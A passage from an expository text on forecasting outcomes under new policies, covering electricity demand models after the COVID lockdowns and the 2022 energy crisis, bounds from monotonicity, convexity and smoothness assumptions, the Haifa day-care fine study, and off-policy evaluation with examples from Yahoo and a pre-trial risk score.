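Monthly averages don't show how large the errors were in the first days, when there was little or no French lockdown data to update the models with. Italy had locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues fine-tuned a similar model on Italian data and recorded how its coefficients changed. They scaled these changes by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added them to the French coefficients. On 16 and 17 March, the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 1,984 megawatts with this method, 2,674 with the Kalman filter and break date, and 3,005 with the original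 GAM.

The advantage disappeared in the second month, when Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. The copied changes then produced an error of 6.09%, about twice that of the uncorrected GAM. Fine-tuning on French data removed this problem.

The combination in the last row gives more weight to methods that have recently done well. One of the combined methods treated every day as a Saturday. It was a poor forecast by itself, with an error of 6.09% in the first month, but its predictions were too low while the others were too high. Including it reduced the combination's error in that month from 3.01% to 2.54%.

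*State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes another method of this kind, which won a contest to forecast demand at an undisclosed location in January and February 2021. Models fitted to data from before 2020 drifted badly, while models based only on past demand adapted but missed the effects of weather. The ARIMA row above shows the same trade-off. ARIMA's error rose much less than the GAM's in the first month, but it was already 4.10% before the lockdown. The winning entry kept the weather effects and used Kalman filters to adjust them.

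### Retraining and mobility data

Refitting models on new data after lockdown began barely changed their forecast errors in New York City, according to Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021) in *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*. A random forest's error rose from 2.84% before 21 March 2020 to 8.20% between then and the end of June, and it was still 8.20% after updating on new observations. A neural network's error rose from 3.10% to 8.63%, and was 8.73% after updating. Adding a simple linear correction based on the previous day's mobility (people's movements, as recorded by their phones) instead reduced the errors to 6.15% for the forest and 5.25% for the network.

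Ruan and colleagues do not explain why updating failed. One likely reason is that a few weeks of new data count for little among years of old data if no input tells the two regimes apart. But discarding the old data does not reliably help either. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared four neural networks on 12 regions of the United States and Europe in the first half of May 2020. The averages across regions, calculated from their results, are:

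| Training data | Average error (%) |
|---|---|
| 2018 and 2019 | 11.4 |
| 15 February to 30 April 2020 | 11.3 |
| The same weeks of 2020, with mobility data | 5.4 |
| The same, with several regions trained together | 3.1 |

Retraining on only the recent weeks made the forecast worse in seven of the 12 regions. In Boston, the error rose from 6.6% to 15.3%. Adding mobility data made the forecast better in every region than retraining without it, and training on several regions together helped further because the regions were at different stages of closing and reopening.

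These figures probably overstate how much forecasts in actual use worsened. Chen and colleagues' original network had an error of 22.7% for France, several times that of the French GAM, although the test dates differ. Grid operators also adjusted their forecasts by hand. On a sample of days, California's published forecasts were on average 1.28% too high in April 2019 and 5.39% too high in April 2020. Germany's went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high.

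A random forest can work well after a break if it has a narrower task. In *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting*, Antoniadis, Gaucher and Goude (2021) kept the old French GAM and trained a forest to predict only its errors. They refitted the forest every day on data since 16 March, with mobility and an index of government restrictions among its inputs. This reduced the error during lockdown from 4.82% to 2.41%, and combining forecasts for individual regions reduced it to 2.08%. A forest can't predict beyond the outcomes it has seen, which helped here by preventing wild corrections based on a few days of data.

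Mobility data did not help everywhere. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (Wang and Wang, 2021) tested three kinds of neural network on New York State in the ten weeks after its stay-at-home order. Adding mobility as an input lowered one network's error slightly, from 5.32% to 5.21%, but raised the errors of the other two. COVID case counts were a worse input than mobility. Training only on weekends from before the order, on the assumption that a weekday under lockdown would resemble a weekend, reduced the errors of all three networks from between 4.5% and 5.3% to between 3.9% and 4.1%, without using any data from after the order.

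### Forecasting a year ahead

Daily updating is little use for planning power stations a year ahead, and it can even make forecasts worse. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (Zimmermann and Ziel, 2024) tested year-ahead forecasts for 24 European countries. Its model estimates the current level of demand and projects it forward. Forecasts made in spring 2020 therefore extended the lockdown's low demand through the following year, but demand recovered soon after restrictions ended.

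Zimmermann and Ziel then gave the model an indicator of which weeks would fall under lockdown, information that no real forecaster had. In France, the average error over all forecasts, from roughly 2019 to early 2024, fell only from 3.76 to 3.60 GW, and a version that ignored shifts in the level of demand had a lower error of 3.53 GW. In Germany, the indicator reduced the error from 2.32 to 2.29 GW, the lowest of the three versions.

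Most of the remaining error has other causes, such as weather that nobody can predict a year ahead, and there was no lockdown during most of the period. But the indicator only marks when lockdowns were in force, so it assigns the same effect to every lockdown week, 5.6 GW in France, even though people behaved differently in later lockdowns.

### The energy savings of 2022

Europe's energy crisis caused another break. Gas prices had been rising since 2021, and in October 2022 the European Union required its members to cut electricity demand at peak hours by 5%. France also asked its citizens to reduce their energy use by 10% over two years. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023), in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting*, estimate that French demand between 10 October 2022 and 1 March 2023 was 10.6% lower than expected from the temperature and calendar.

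They tested the same type of GAM as Obst and colleagues from September 2022 to February 2023. Excluding holidays, its percentage error was 2.6%, up 87% from about 1.4% in the same season of 2019–2020. A Kalman filter that also learns how fast to adapt reduced this to 1.3%. Demand fell by about as much as in the first lockdown, but over about five weeks instead of a few days, so the model had more time to correct its forecasts using the previous day's demand. In a simpler version of the model without past demand, the error on all days, including holidays, rose from 2.5% in the preceding summer to 9.6%, compared with a rise from 1.5% to 4.3% when past demand was included.

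Doumèche and colleagues also used phone records to estimate how many people were at work. Replacing the calendar with this measure only reduced the error from 9.6% to 8.1%, so most of the savings must have come from something else, perhaps lower heating. An input that captures the main effect of one policy can miss most of the effect of another. The study also can't separate the effect of the policies from the effect of high prices, and demand began to fall in early September, a month before the EU regulation.

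### What each repair needs

Kalman filtering, fine-tuning and retraining need observations from after the break, so they can correct the next day's forecast once a policy is in force but can't help a government decide whether to adopt it. The Italian method provided a forecast for the first day, but only because Italy had acted first and people there initially responded in a similar way, so it could not have helped Italy itself.

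Forecasting demand from mobility data requires a relationship between the two that still holds after the policy change, and most of these studies had to estimate it from lockdown data. A forecaster also needs to know how much people will move under the new policy. Chen and colleagues' model could not predict this, so they had to assume a level of mobility when they projected Seattle's demand for January 2021. They projected that peak demand would be over 300 megawatts lower if mobility stayed as low as in spring 2020 than if it were normal.

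None of this is available for a policy that nobody has tried anywhere. Training on past weekends comes closest because it uses only old data, but someone has to recognise in advance that a lockdown will resemble a weekend. The city in the bus example has no such precedent for a $3.00 fare, and it can use counts of cars and bicycles to learn where passengers went only after they have stopped taking the bus.

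## What can be predicted if the outcome is known only to rise or fall with the policy?

The city has no precedent for a $3.00 fare, but it can be fairly sure that a higher fare will not attract riders. *Monotonicity* is the property that an outcome never falls, or never rises, as an input increases. Suppose that trips never rise with the fare, and that the three counts are the true averages at their fares. Then

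trips at $3.00 ≤ trips at $2.00 = 86 thousand

The counts at $1.00 and $1.50 don't narrow the range, because they only give higher ceilings of 100 and 92 thousand trips. Only a count at a fare above $3.00 could give a floor above zero. If the city had once charged $4.00 and counted 60 thousand trips, it could expect at least 60 thousand at $3.00. Without such a count, the floor is zero, since the number of trips can't be negative, and the range is 0 to 86 thousand. For an outcome with no natural limit on the side that the data leave unbounded, the range would have only one bound.

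Monotonicity is much more informative between two observed fares. At $1.75, for example, trips must lie between 86 and 92 thousand. But at $2.01, just above the highest observed fare, the range is 0 to 86 thousand, because a monotone curve can drop suddenly.

Of the six forecasts for $3.00 in the earlier table, this range excludes only the highest, 92 thousand. It also does not answer the city's budget question, because revenue, now $172,000 a day, could be anything from zero to $258,000 at the new fare. Programmers can force a neural network or a tree ensemble to be monotone, but this only selects one curve within the range, and the choice still depends on the method's inductive bias.

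### Adding convexity

Suppose the city also assumes that each further dollar deters no more riders than the last. This property is called *convexity*, and it is plausible if the riders who care most about price leave first. It provides a floor in three steps:

1. Between $1.50 and $2.00, trips fell from 92 to 86 thousand, which is a rate of 12 thousand per dollar.
2. By convexity, they fall no faster than this beyond $2.00.
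3. A fare of $3.00 is one dollar higher, so there are at least 86 − 12 = 74 thousand trips.

The upper limit of 86 thousand still comes from monotonicity. Convexity alone would allow trips to rise again, as they do in the earlier quadratic, which is convex.

With both assumptions, the range is 74 to 86 thousand trips, and revenue is between $222,000 and $258,000. The city can now conclude that the higher fare will bring in more money. The range excludes the straight line's forecast of 72 thousand, because that line averages the steep early decline with the gentler later one. The quadratic's forecast of 80 thousand is in the middle. The range widens by 12 thousand trips for each additional dollar of fare, until its lower end reaches zero at about $9.17.

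Errors in the counts affect the floor more than the ceiling. The floor equals three times the count at $2.00 minus twice the count at $1.50. If the true average at $2.00 were 85 thousand instead of 86 thousand, the ceiling would fall by one thousand and the floor by three thousand.

A more serious risk is that convexity is false. Suppose riders switch to cycling above $2.50, as in the earlier example, and only 40 thousand trips remain at $3.00. This is consistent with monotonicity and all three counts, but revenue would fall to $120,000, when the city had expected a gain of at least $50,000.

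*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes the general procedure. The analyst starts with the range that the data alone allow, then adds assumptions and reports how each one changes the range. Here, all the evidence that revenue will rise comes from the second assumption.

### When each person has experienced only one policy

The bus calculation treats the three counts as points on one curve. But policy data often come from different people under different treatments, who may also differ in other ways. Economists who study the effect of schooling on wages, for example, observe each person's wage at only one level of schooling.

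In 1997, the economist Charles Manski worked out what monotonicity implies in this situation. Let y(t) be the wage a person would earn with t years of schooling. *Monotone treatment response* is the assumption that no individual's wage would fall with more schooling:

y(t₂) ≥ y(t₁) whenever t₂ ≥ t₁

Suppose we want the average wage if everyone had 16 years of schooling, the usual length for a college degree. People with exactly 16 years would earn what they earn now. People with more would earn at most their current wage, and people with less would earn at least their current wage. Since wages have no natural maximum, there is no upper limit for this last group or for the average.

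In *Monotone Instrumental Variables* (2000), Manski and John Pepper derived an upper bound by assuming that people who choose more schooling would, on average, earn at least as much as others at any given level of schooling, perhaps because they are more able. This assumption, which they called *monotone treatment selection*, implies that if high-school graduates had gone to college, their average wage would be no higher than that of actual college graduates.

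Okumura and Usui (2014), in *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*, applied these two assumptions to 1,280 white men in full-time work from the 2000 wave of the US National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. Manski and Pepper's original application used the 1994 wave. Wages are in logarithms, so a difference of 0.1 means about 10% higher pay. The last column, calculated from Okumura and Usui's averages, gives the most a degree could add to each group's wage compared with finishing high school only.

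| Years of schooling | Share of men (%) | Average log wage | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | 7.8 | 2.516 | 0.735 |
| 12 | 42.3 | 2.727 | 0.524 |
| 13–15 | 18.4 | 2.980 | 0.524 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 3.251 | 0.524 |
| Over 16 | 13.4 | 3.336 | 0.609 |

Men with 12 years of schooling have an average log wage of 2.727. With a degree, they would average at most 3.251, a gain of 0.524. Men who left school earlier could average as little as their current 2.516 with a high-school education, which allows a larger gain from college. The weighted average of the maximum gains is 0.552 for four years of college, or 0.138 a year, which is about 15% higher pay. The lower bound is zero because neither assumption rules out that schooling has no effect.

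An upper bound of 0.138 is not very informative because it excludes neither a simple estimate from the same data nor any of the earlier US estimates. Comparing the wages of college and high-school graduates in the data gives 0.131 a year, and the earlier estimates ranged from 0.052 to 0.132.

Okumura and Usui then added diminishing returns, or *concavity*, meaning that each further step of schooling raises log wages by no more than the one before. Without monotone selection, concavity gives a weak upper bound of 0.608 a year. All three assumptions together give 0.115, or between 0.119 and 0.129 after corrections for small samples. The corrections are needed because the method picks the highest or lowest of several noisy averages, which tends to make the range too narrow. The upper confidence limits are 0.141 to 0.143, so sampling error could still explain the difference from the simple comparison.

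Both added assumptions are open to doubt. Monotone selection fails if people choose the education that suits their skills. For example, some college graduates might have been worse electricians than the people who became electricians. Concavity fails if employers pay extra for a diploma. *Unobserved Ability and the Return to Schooling*, which used the same survey, estimated that each year of school up to grade 11 added 1% or less to wages, and grade 12 added 3.7%. A year added more than 10% only from grade 14 to grade 16. These figures come from a model with its own assumptions, but they suggest returns increase over this range.

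Monotone selection is also less useful when the policy is new. It gives an upper bound at 16 years of schooling only because some men in the data have at least that much. If none did, the forecaster would have only the lower bound from monotone response, unless another assumption, such as concavity, supplied an upper bound.

### Monotone instrumental variables

Monotone selection is a special case of a broader method. Economists often look for an *instrumental variable*, which divides people into groups that would have the same average outcome under the same treatment. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, note that researchers often disagree about whether a proposed instrument satisfies this condition. Their alternative, a *monotone instrumental variable*, only has to put the groups in order:

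average y(t) in the higher group ≥ average y(t) in the lower group, for every t

A test score could serve as a monotone instrument but not as an ordinary one, because people with high scores may well earn more than people with low scores at any level of schooling. Monotone selection is the case in which the instrument is the amount of schooling people actually chose.

Suppose the data show that the average wage with a degree is between $15 and $40 an hour for people with low scores, and between $12 and $30 for people with high scores. The low scorers' average can't exceed the high scorers', so it is at most $30, and the high scorers' average is at least $15. Both ranges shrink to between $15 and $30, as they would if the two averages had to be equal. But if the high scorers' range had been $20 to $45, the ordering wouldn't have narrowed either range, because both limits would already be higher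 than the low scorers' corresponding limits.

Manski and Pepper (1998), in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, tried men's scores on a US military aptitude test as the instrument. The scores alone did little to narrow the range of possible returns to schooling, but they gave fairly tight bounds when combined with the assumptions of monotone response and monotone selection.

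### Shape restrictions on gasoline demand

Shape restrictions can also make an estimate more precise within the range of the data. A flexible curve fitted to noisy purchase data may slope upwards at some prices, as if people bought more of a product because it cost more. An analyst can prevent this by choosing a rigid formula, but the formula may be wrong elsewhere. The analyst can instead keep the flexible curve and rule out only shapes that conflict with economic theory.

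Blundell, Horowitz and Parey (2011), in *Measuring the price responsiveness of gasoline demand*, did this with data from a US household travel survey. The restrictions were consistent with the data and removed the anomalous behaviour of a standard flexible estimate. Middle-income consumers responded more to price than poorer or richer ones, and Canadian data gave similar results. If they had also required price sensitivity to rise or fall steadily with income, Blundell, Horowitz and Parey would have missed this pattern.

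Later work on US gasoline demand, *Nonparametric Estimation of a Nonseparable Demand Function under the Slutsky Inequality Restriction*, imposed a condition from the theory of consumer choice. A price rise makes gasoline more expensive relative to other goods, and it also leaves the household poorer. By the Slutsky inequality, a household that received enough money to offset the second effect would not buy more gasoline than before:

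(change in gallons per dollar of price) + gallons × (change in gallons per dollar of income) ≤ 0

If a household buys 1,000 gallons a year, a price rise of 10 cents a gallon costs it about $100. If it would buy 10 more gallons with an extra $1,000 of income, the inequality requires it to cut its purchases by at least one gallon, whereas monotonicity would let them stay the same. The restriction improved the estimator's performance in limited samples, and the results showed that heavy and moderate users behave differently. Above the highest observed price, however, the inequality sets only a minimum fall in demand, so it slightly reduces the upper bound on demand without providing a lower bound.

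### A fine that increased lateness

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested the plausible assumption that people do less of something when they are fined for it. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay if parents came late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late. For comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres cancelled the fine at the start of week 17, without volunteering a reason.

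The table gives the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week, calculated from the published results.

| Weeks | Centres with the fine | Centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–16, fine in force | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

A forecaster who assumed that lateness never rises with the fine would have predicted at most 8.0 late pick-ups a week. The actual number was twice that. Even without that assumption, no model with the fine as its only input can fit the data, because the fine was zero both before week 5 and after week 16 (the last row), but lateness was more than twice as high in the second period.

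It was wrong to assume that the fine changed only the cost of being late. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. One is that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and the fine suggested that nothing worse would follow. The other is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, and now saw it as a service they could buy. Both can explain why lateness stayed high, since parents had learned that the centre was lenient or had got used to treating the teacher's time as for sale.

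In a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib in 2005, the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein objected that nobody had checked the research assistants' records, and reported being unable to get permission to speak to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment at ten centres with records for each family, and the managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness again rose under the fine, and rose further after it ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. This strengthens the original finding, although the same researchers ran both studies with the same small fine.

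### Does introducing a price start a new regime?

A defender of monotonicity can reply that lateness does fall as the fine rises once a centre has a fine, and that the experiment instead compared having no price for lateness with having one. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They also describe an experiment in which students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who received a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those who were offered no payment per answer. They conclude that having no price is not simply the limit of having very low prices.

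In *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2026) formally state the underlying assumption for a different policy, a quota that makes judges release more defendants before trial. Their method requires the quota to affect crime only by changing which defendants go free. If it also weakened deterrence, people who had never been arrested might commit more crimes, and the assumption would fail. Similarly, the fine in Haifa could affect lateness through parents' beliefs as well as its cost.

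The reply preserves monotonicity but makes it much less useful for forecasting. If the fine starts a new regime, the 8.0 late pick-ups a week before it belong to the old one and do not limit how many there could be under the fine. A forecaster would also have to recognise the new regime in advance, since anyone can explain a failed prediction afterwards by saying that the regime changed. The rule in force is not enough to identify the regime, because cancelling the fine did not bring back the old behaviour.

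A new penalty can also work as intended. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) studied after-school centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began charging late parents in January 2013. Parents were charged €1 to €10 per quarter of an hour, depending on family income, and the town could exclude children whose parents were repeatedly late. In the 11 centres with records for both years, late pick-ups from January to May fell 42%, from 271 in 2012 to 157 in 2013.

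There was no comparison group, and lateness rose in three of the 11 centres. But centres had recorded late pick-ups less carefully in 2012, so the true fall may have been larger. Deschamps and Pénin attribute the fall to the size of the penalty, the threat of exclusion, a year of consultation that included parents, and letters that stressed the burden on staff. Since the town introduced all of these together, its records cannot show which mattered.

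The assumption is safer for the bus city, because its passengers already pay and a rise from $2.00 to $3.00 only changes an existing price. It would be riskier if the city made its buses free for a year and then brought back the $2.00 fare. Some passengers might by then regard free travel as a right and refuse to pay, while others might have sold their cars and come to depend on the bus. The number of trips could then be higher or lower than the old count of 86 thousand.

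## How far beyond the observed range does smoothness carry a prediction?

Monotonicity gave the city no useful floor for trips at $3.00, because a monotone curve can drop suddenly. Smoothness assumptions limit how fast it can drop. The simplest is a *Lipschitz constraint*, which sets a limit L on how much the outcome can change per unit of change in the input:

|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ L |x − x₀|

Here f(x) is the average number of trips at fare x, and x₀ is a fare that the city has already charged. Suppose the city assumes that L is 20 thousand trips per dollar. Each of the three counts then gives a range for $3.00:

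| Observed fare | Trips (thousands) | Distance to $3.00 | Range at $3.00 (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 100 | $2.00 | 60 to 140 |
| $1.50 | 92 | $1.50 | 62 to 122 |
| $2.00 | 86 | $1.00 | 66 to 106 |

The true number must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 66 and 106 thousand. Monotonicity lowers the upper limit to 86 thousand. With 66 to 86 thousand trips, revenue would be between $198,000 and $258,000, compared with $172,000 now. The city can again conclude that the higher fare will raise revenue, this time without assuming convexity.

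The predicted range widens as the fare rises further above those observed. Under both assumptions, each additional dollar lowers the bottom of the range by 20 thousand trips and leaves the top unchanged. The range is 84 to 86 thousand trips at $2.10 and 46 to 86 thousand at $4.00, and the bottom reaches zero at $6.30.

Only the count at $2.00 affects the result, because the other two fares are further away. For noisy data, *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) cites a similar result by Armstrong and Kolesár, that the estimate with the smallest worst-case error under a Lipschitz constraint uses only nearby observations, especially when L is large. Long records of much lower fares would therefore do little to improve the forecast.

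### Where the limit comes from

The data give a minimum for L but no maximum. Trips fell at a rate of 16 thousand per dollar between $1.00 and $1.50, so any L below 16 contradicts the counts. In the earlier example where riders switch to cycling, the three counts are the same, but trips fall by 46 thousand between $2.00 and $3.00, so L would have to be at least 46. Counting passengers for another year at the old fares would make the counts more accurate but would not reveal that drop.

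This problem arises even in the simulations in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026), where the true outcome curve is known. For one curve, the paper takes L from the steepest slope within a limited range of inputs. In every simulated setting, fewer than 1% of the values under the new policy fall outside that range. The paper notes that this does not establish the limit everywhere, which its theorem requires.

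An analyst can avoid choosing a single L by working backwards from the decision. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, recommend deciding what a policy must achieve, then asking how smooth the outcome would have to be to guarantee it. The city needs about 57.3 thousand trips at $3.00 to match its current revenue. The floor is 86 − L thousand trips, so the fare rise is sure to at least match that revenue if L is at most 28.7. The city then has to judge whether ridership could fall more than 1.8 times as steeply as the steepest decline in the data, which is easier to discuss with a transport planner than an abstract constant.

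### Slopes no more extreme than those observed

Pfister and Bühlmann take the limits from the data instead. They assume that, in every direction, the outcome curve's steepest and shallowest slopes both occur within the support. Outside the support, the curve can take any shape whose slopes stay within that range.

With one input, let a be the lowest slope on the support and b the highest. The simplest form of Taylor's theorem gives

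f(x) = f(x₀) + f′(ξ)(x − x₀)

for some point ξ between x₀ and x. The slope f′(ξ) is unknown if ξ lies outside the support, but by assumption it is between a and b. For any x above x₀, this gives

f(x₀) + a(x − x₀) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + b(x − x₀)

The inequality holds for every starting point x₀ in the support, so the analyst can use the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

The city's counts fell by 16 thousand per dollar over the first fare rise and by 12 thousand over the second. If the city treats −16 and −12 as a and b, the limits at $3.00 are:

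- 68 to 76 thousand trips, starting from $1.00
- 68 to 74 thousand, starting from $1.50
- 70 to 74 thousand, starting from $2.00

Together they give 70 to 74 thousand, a much narrower range than the 66 to 86 thousand from the Lipschitz constraint and monotonicity, mainly because the ceiling has dropped by 12 thousand. The Lipschitz constraint allows demand to level off beyond $2.00, whereas the new assumption requires it to keep falling by at least 12 thousand trips per dollar. The counts do not establish that it will, since the earlier quadratic passes through all three of them and gives 80 thousand, which is above the new ceiling.

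If the city also assumes convexity, the floor rises to 74 thousand, as it did before. This equals the ceiling, so the forecast is exactly 74 thousand. Under convexity the slope cannot fall as the fare increases, so the highest slope on the support is at its upper end. Beyond that point the slope still cannot fall, and Pfister and Bühlmann's assumption prevents it from rising any higher, so the two assumptions together always extend the curve in a straight line.

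The city has narrowed a range of 0 to 86 thousand to one number by adding assumptions, without any new observations. Even the slopes of −16 and −12 are partly assumed, because each is an average over 50 cents and the curve may be steeper or shallower in between. Pfister and Bühlmann's method is meant for inputs that vary continuously, so that an analyst can estimate the slope at each point, which can't be done with three isolated fares.

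#### Slopes or curvature?

The assumption about slopes fails for any curve that keeps getting steeper, such as the earlier one for braking distance, 0.005 times the square of the speed. Between 80 and 100 km/h, its slope rises from 0.8 to 1.0 metres per km/h. The method therefore predicts a distance of 74 to 80 metres at 130 km/h, but the true distance is 84.5 metres.

Pfister and Bühlmann also allow assumptions of higher order. The second-order version limits the curvature f″ to its range on the support and uses one more term of Taylor's theorem:

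f(x) = f(x₀) + f′(x₀)(x − x₀) + f″(ξ)(x − x₀)² / 2

The braking formula has a curvature of 0.01 at every speed, so starting from 100 km/h both limits are 50 + 30 + 4.5 = 84.5 metres, which is correct. If the quadratic were the true curve for bus trips, the second-order version would correctly give 80 thousand.

But curvature is harder to estimate than slope, and an error in it causes a prediction error that grows with the square of the distance from the observed inputs. With several inputs, Pfister and Bühlmann's procedure handles only the first-order version. Choosing the order also requires outside knowledge, because the existing data can't show whether slope or curvature stays within its old range outside the observed inputs. The city has no physical law for its passengers like the one the engineers rely on.

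#### Tests on simulated and real data

A forecaster who needs one number can use the midpoint of the two limits. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that, if their assumption holds, the midpoint has the smallest worst-case squared error. For the city, the midpoint is 72 thousand, almost the same as the forecast from the least-squares line.

They also suggest dividing the width of the range by the standard deviation of the noise in the data. A score above 1 means extrapolation adds more uncertainty than the noise does. If trips at a given fare typically vary by 5 thousand from day to day, the city's range of 4 thousand has a score of 0.8. The score can be zero even far from the data if the outcome does not depend on the inputs that have moved.

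In simulations, Pfister and Bühlmann drew random curves made of four straight pieces, with slopes chosen so that the assumption was true, and left a quarter of each input's range out of the training data. A random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine made different predictions outside the support, but the differences disappeared when the researchers used the midpoint of the limits estimated from each model. The limits based on a linear regression stayed wrong no matter how much data it had, because a straight line could not fit the curves even within the support.

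The score was also a better warning of large errors than distance from the data. Half of the test points lay outside the support. When Pfister and Bühlmann ranked all the points by distance to the nearest observation, the error rose sharply after the first 50%. When they ranked the points by score, the error stayed low for about the first 75%, because the score identified points outside the support that the method could still predict well. These results show that the calculation works when its assumption is true, but they provide little evidence about how often real relationships satisfy it.

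The two tests on real data are more informative. One was to predict the mass of a tree's leaves from the area of its crown, and the other was to predict the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, from their size and weight. Pfister and Bühlmann sorted each dataset by crown area or shell length, cut it into eight groups and predicted each group from the other seven. They compared several standard ways of producing intervals that should contain 80% of the outcomes.

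The standard intervals performed well on random splits but contained too few outcomes in some of the sorted groups. This was true even of conformal methods, which use held-out data to adjust the width of their intervals. The intervals that allowed for extrapolation contained enough outcomes in every group, though they sometimes contained more than 80% of them.

These results are encouraging, but only the first and last of the eight groups test prediction beyond the range of the others. The six in between test prediction within that range. Trees and shellfish also don't react to a policy, whereas bus passengers can. Pfister and Bühlmann say the condition on slopes can't be checked.

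### Judging a new rule from records of the old one

Many policies are rules for deciding who gets what, such as which patients receive a drug or which applicants receive a loan. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new decision rule would work from data collected under an old one. The standard method gives each recorded case a weight:

weight = probability of the decision under the new rule / probability under the old rule

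If the old rule gave the drug to a certain kind of patient 20% of the time and the new rule would give it 60% of the time, each such patient who received it counts three times. The method requires *overlap*, which means that for every kind of patient, the old rule sometimes made each decision the new rule might make. If the old rule never gave the drug to patients over 80, there are no records of treated patients in that group to weight, and predicting their results with the drug requires extrapolation.

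Khan and colleagues split the value of the new rule into two parts. They estimate the part with overlap by weighting, and they use a Lipschitz constraint to find a range for the rest. For a case i without overlap, the lower limit on the expected outcome is

the highest value of μ(xⱼ) − L · d(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all recorded cases j

where μ(xⱼ) is the estimated average outcome for cases like j, and d is the distance between the two cases. The upper limit is the lowest value of μ(xⱼ) + L · d(xᵢ, xⱼ). This is the calculation from the bus table with more inputs. Khan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, no method can give a narrower range under the same assumption.

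With several inputs, the analyst also has to choose how to measure distance. For the bus system, the forecast would depend on how many cents of fare the analyst treats as equivalent to a snowy day. In datasets with very many inputs, most cases are far from each other, so the limits become loose.

#### The test on Yahoo's front page

For ten days in May 2009, Yahoo chose the featured article on its front page at random and recorded whether each visitor clicked on it. Khan and colleagues took one hour of these records, with 16,628 visits, and pretended that visitors who scored 0.5 or less on a characteristic linked to clicking had seen only the more promising half of the articles. This left 10,086 visits.

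They then used these records to evaluate rules with a lower threshold, which would show all the articles to more visitors. With a threshold of 0.30, for example, visitors who scored between 0.30 and 0.5 could see articles that the old rule never showed them. The table compares the Lipschitz ranges for L = 1 with ranges based only on the fact that the chance of a click is between 0 and 1.

| Threshold of the new rule | Visits without overlap (%) | Reduction in width (%) |
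|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8 | 73.5 |
| 0.30 | 10.8 | 79.1 |
| 0.35 | 7.0 | 83.7 |
| 0.40 | 4.3 | 91.5 |

An L of 1 allows the chance of a click to go from 0 to 1 over the full range of a single characteristic, which sounds like a weak assumption. It narrows the ranges so much because most visitors without overlap were similar to visitors in the records. The reduction is smallest for the threshold of 0.25, which goes furthest beyond the old rule.

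Yahoo had chosen the articles at random, so Khan and colleagues could check the results against the full data. Using the fitted model's predictions directly overestimated the click rates. For the larger values of L they tried, the ranges consistently overlapped the 95% confidence intervals from the full data. The researchers also worked backwards from a target click rate and found that a site that wanted at least 4.5% could safely adopt the threshold of 0.30 if L was no more than 0.5.

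#### How a limit can fail as data accumulate

In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues turned a standard dataset on yeast into a decision problem in which they knew the true value of the new rule. They drew samples of different sizes and checked how often the fitted model broke the Lipschitz limit where there was overlap. With L = 2, it never broke the limit in samples of up to 4,000 records, but did so almost 90% of the time in samples of 10,000. An analyst with only 4,000 records would have had no sign that the limit was too strict.

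L = 3 was consistent with the data at every sample size. With 10,000 records, the ranges computed with L = 3 contained the truth, within a small tolerance, 97% of the time. With 1,000 records, they did so only 65% of the time, and ranges computed without a smoothness assumption did so only 75% of the time. The method does not account for sampling error, so its ranges are too narrow when data are scarce.

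### A pre-trial risk score in Dane County

A court faces a harder version of this problem if it wants to change a scoring rule it has applied without exception. The Public Safety Assessment advises US judges on whether to release arrested people before their cases are decided. It flags a person as at risk of committing a new violent offence if they score 4 or more points on five risk factors, including earlier violent convictions and whether the current offence is violent. The flag automatically triggers a recommendation of cash bail and the closest supervision.

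In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) asked whether a different rule would work better in Dane County, Wisconsin. Their data covered 1,891 cases from a randomised trial with a single judge, who received the assessment in 948 cases chosen at random.

The trial randomised whether the judge saw the assessment, but it didn't randomise the flag. Everyone with 4 points or more was flagged and nobody with fewer was, so there was no overlap. The weighting method doesn't work here, because any change to the threshold would lead to decisions that never occurred in the data.

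#### Restricting the effect of the flag

Because the judge did not see the assessment in some cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues could make a weaker assumption. Among cases with the same number of points, they compared those in which the judge saw the assessment with those in which the judge did not, to estimate how showing it changed the share of people who committed no new violent offence. They then assumed that this effect changes smoothly with the number of points. The offence rate may differ greatly between people with 0 and 6 points, but the effect of showing the judge the assessment probably differs less.

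The trial shows the effect of an assessment without a flag on people with 0 to 3 points, and the effect of an assessment with a flag on people with 4 to 6. To evaluate a threshold of 6, we have to extrapolate the effect of an assessment without a flag to people with 4 or 5 points.

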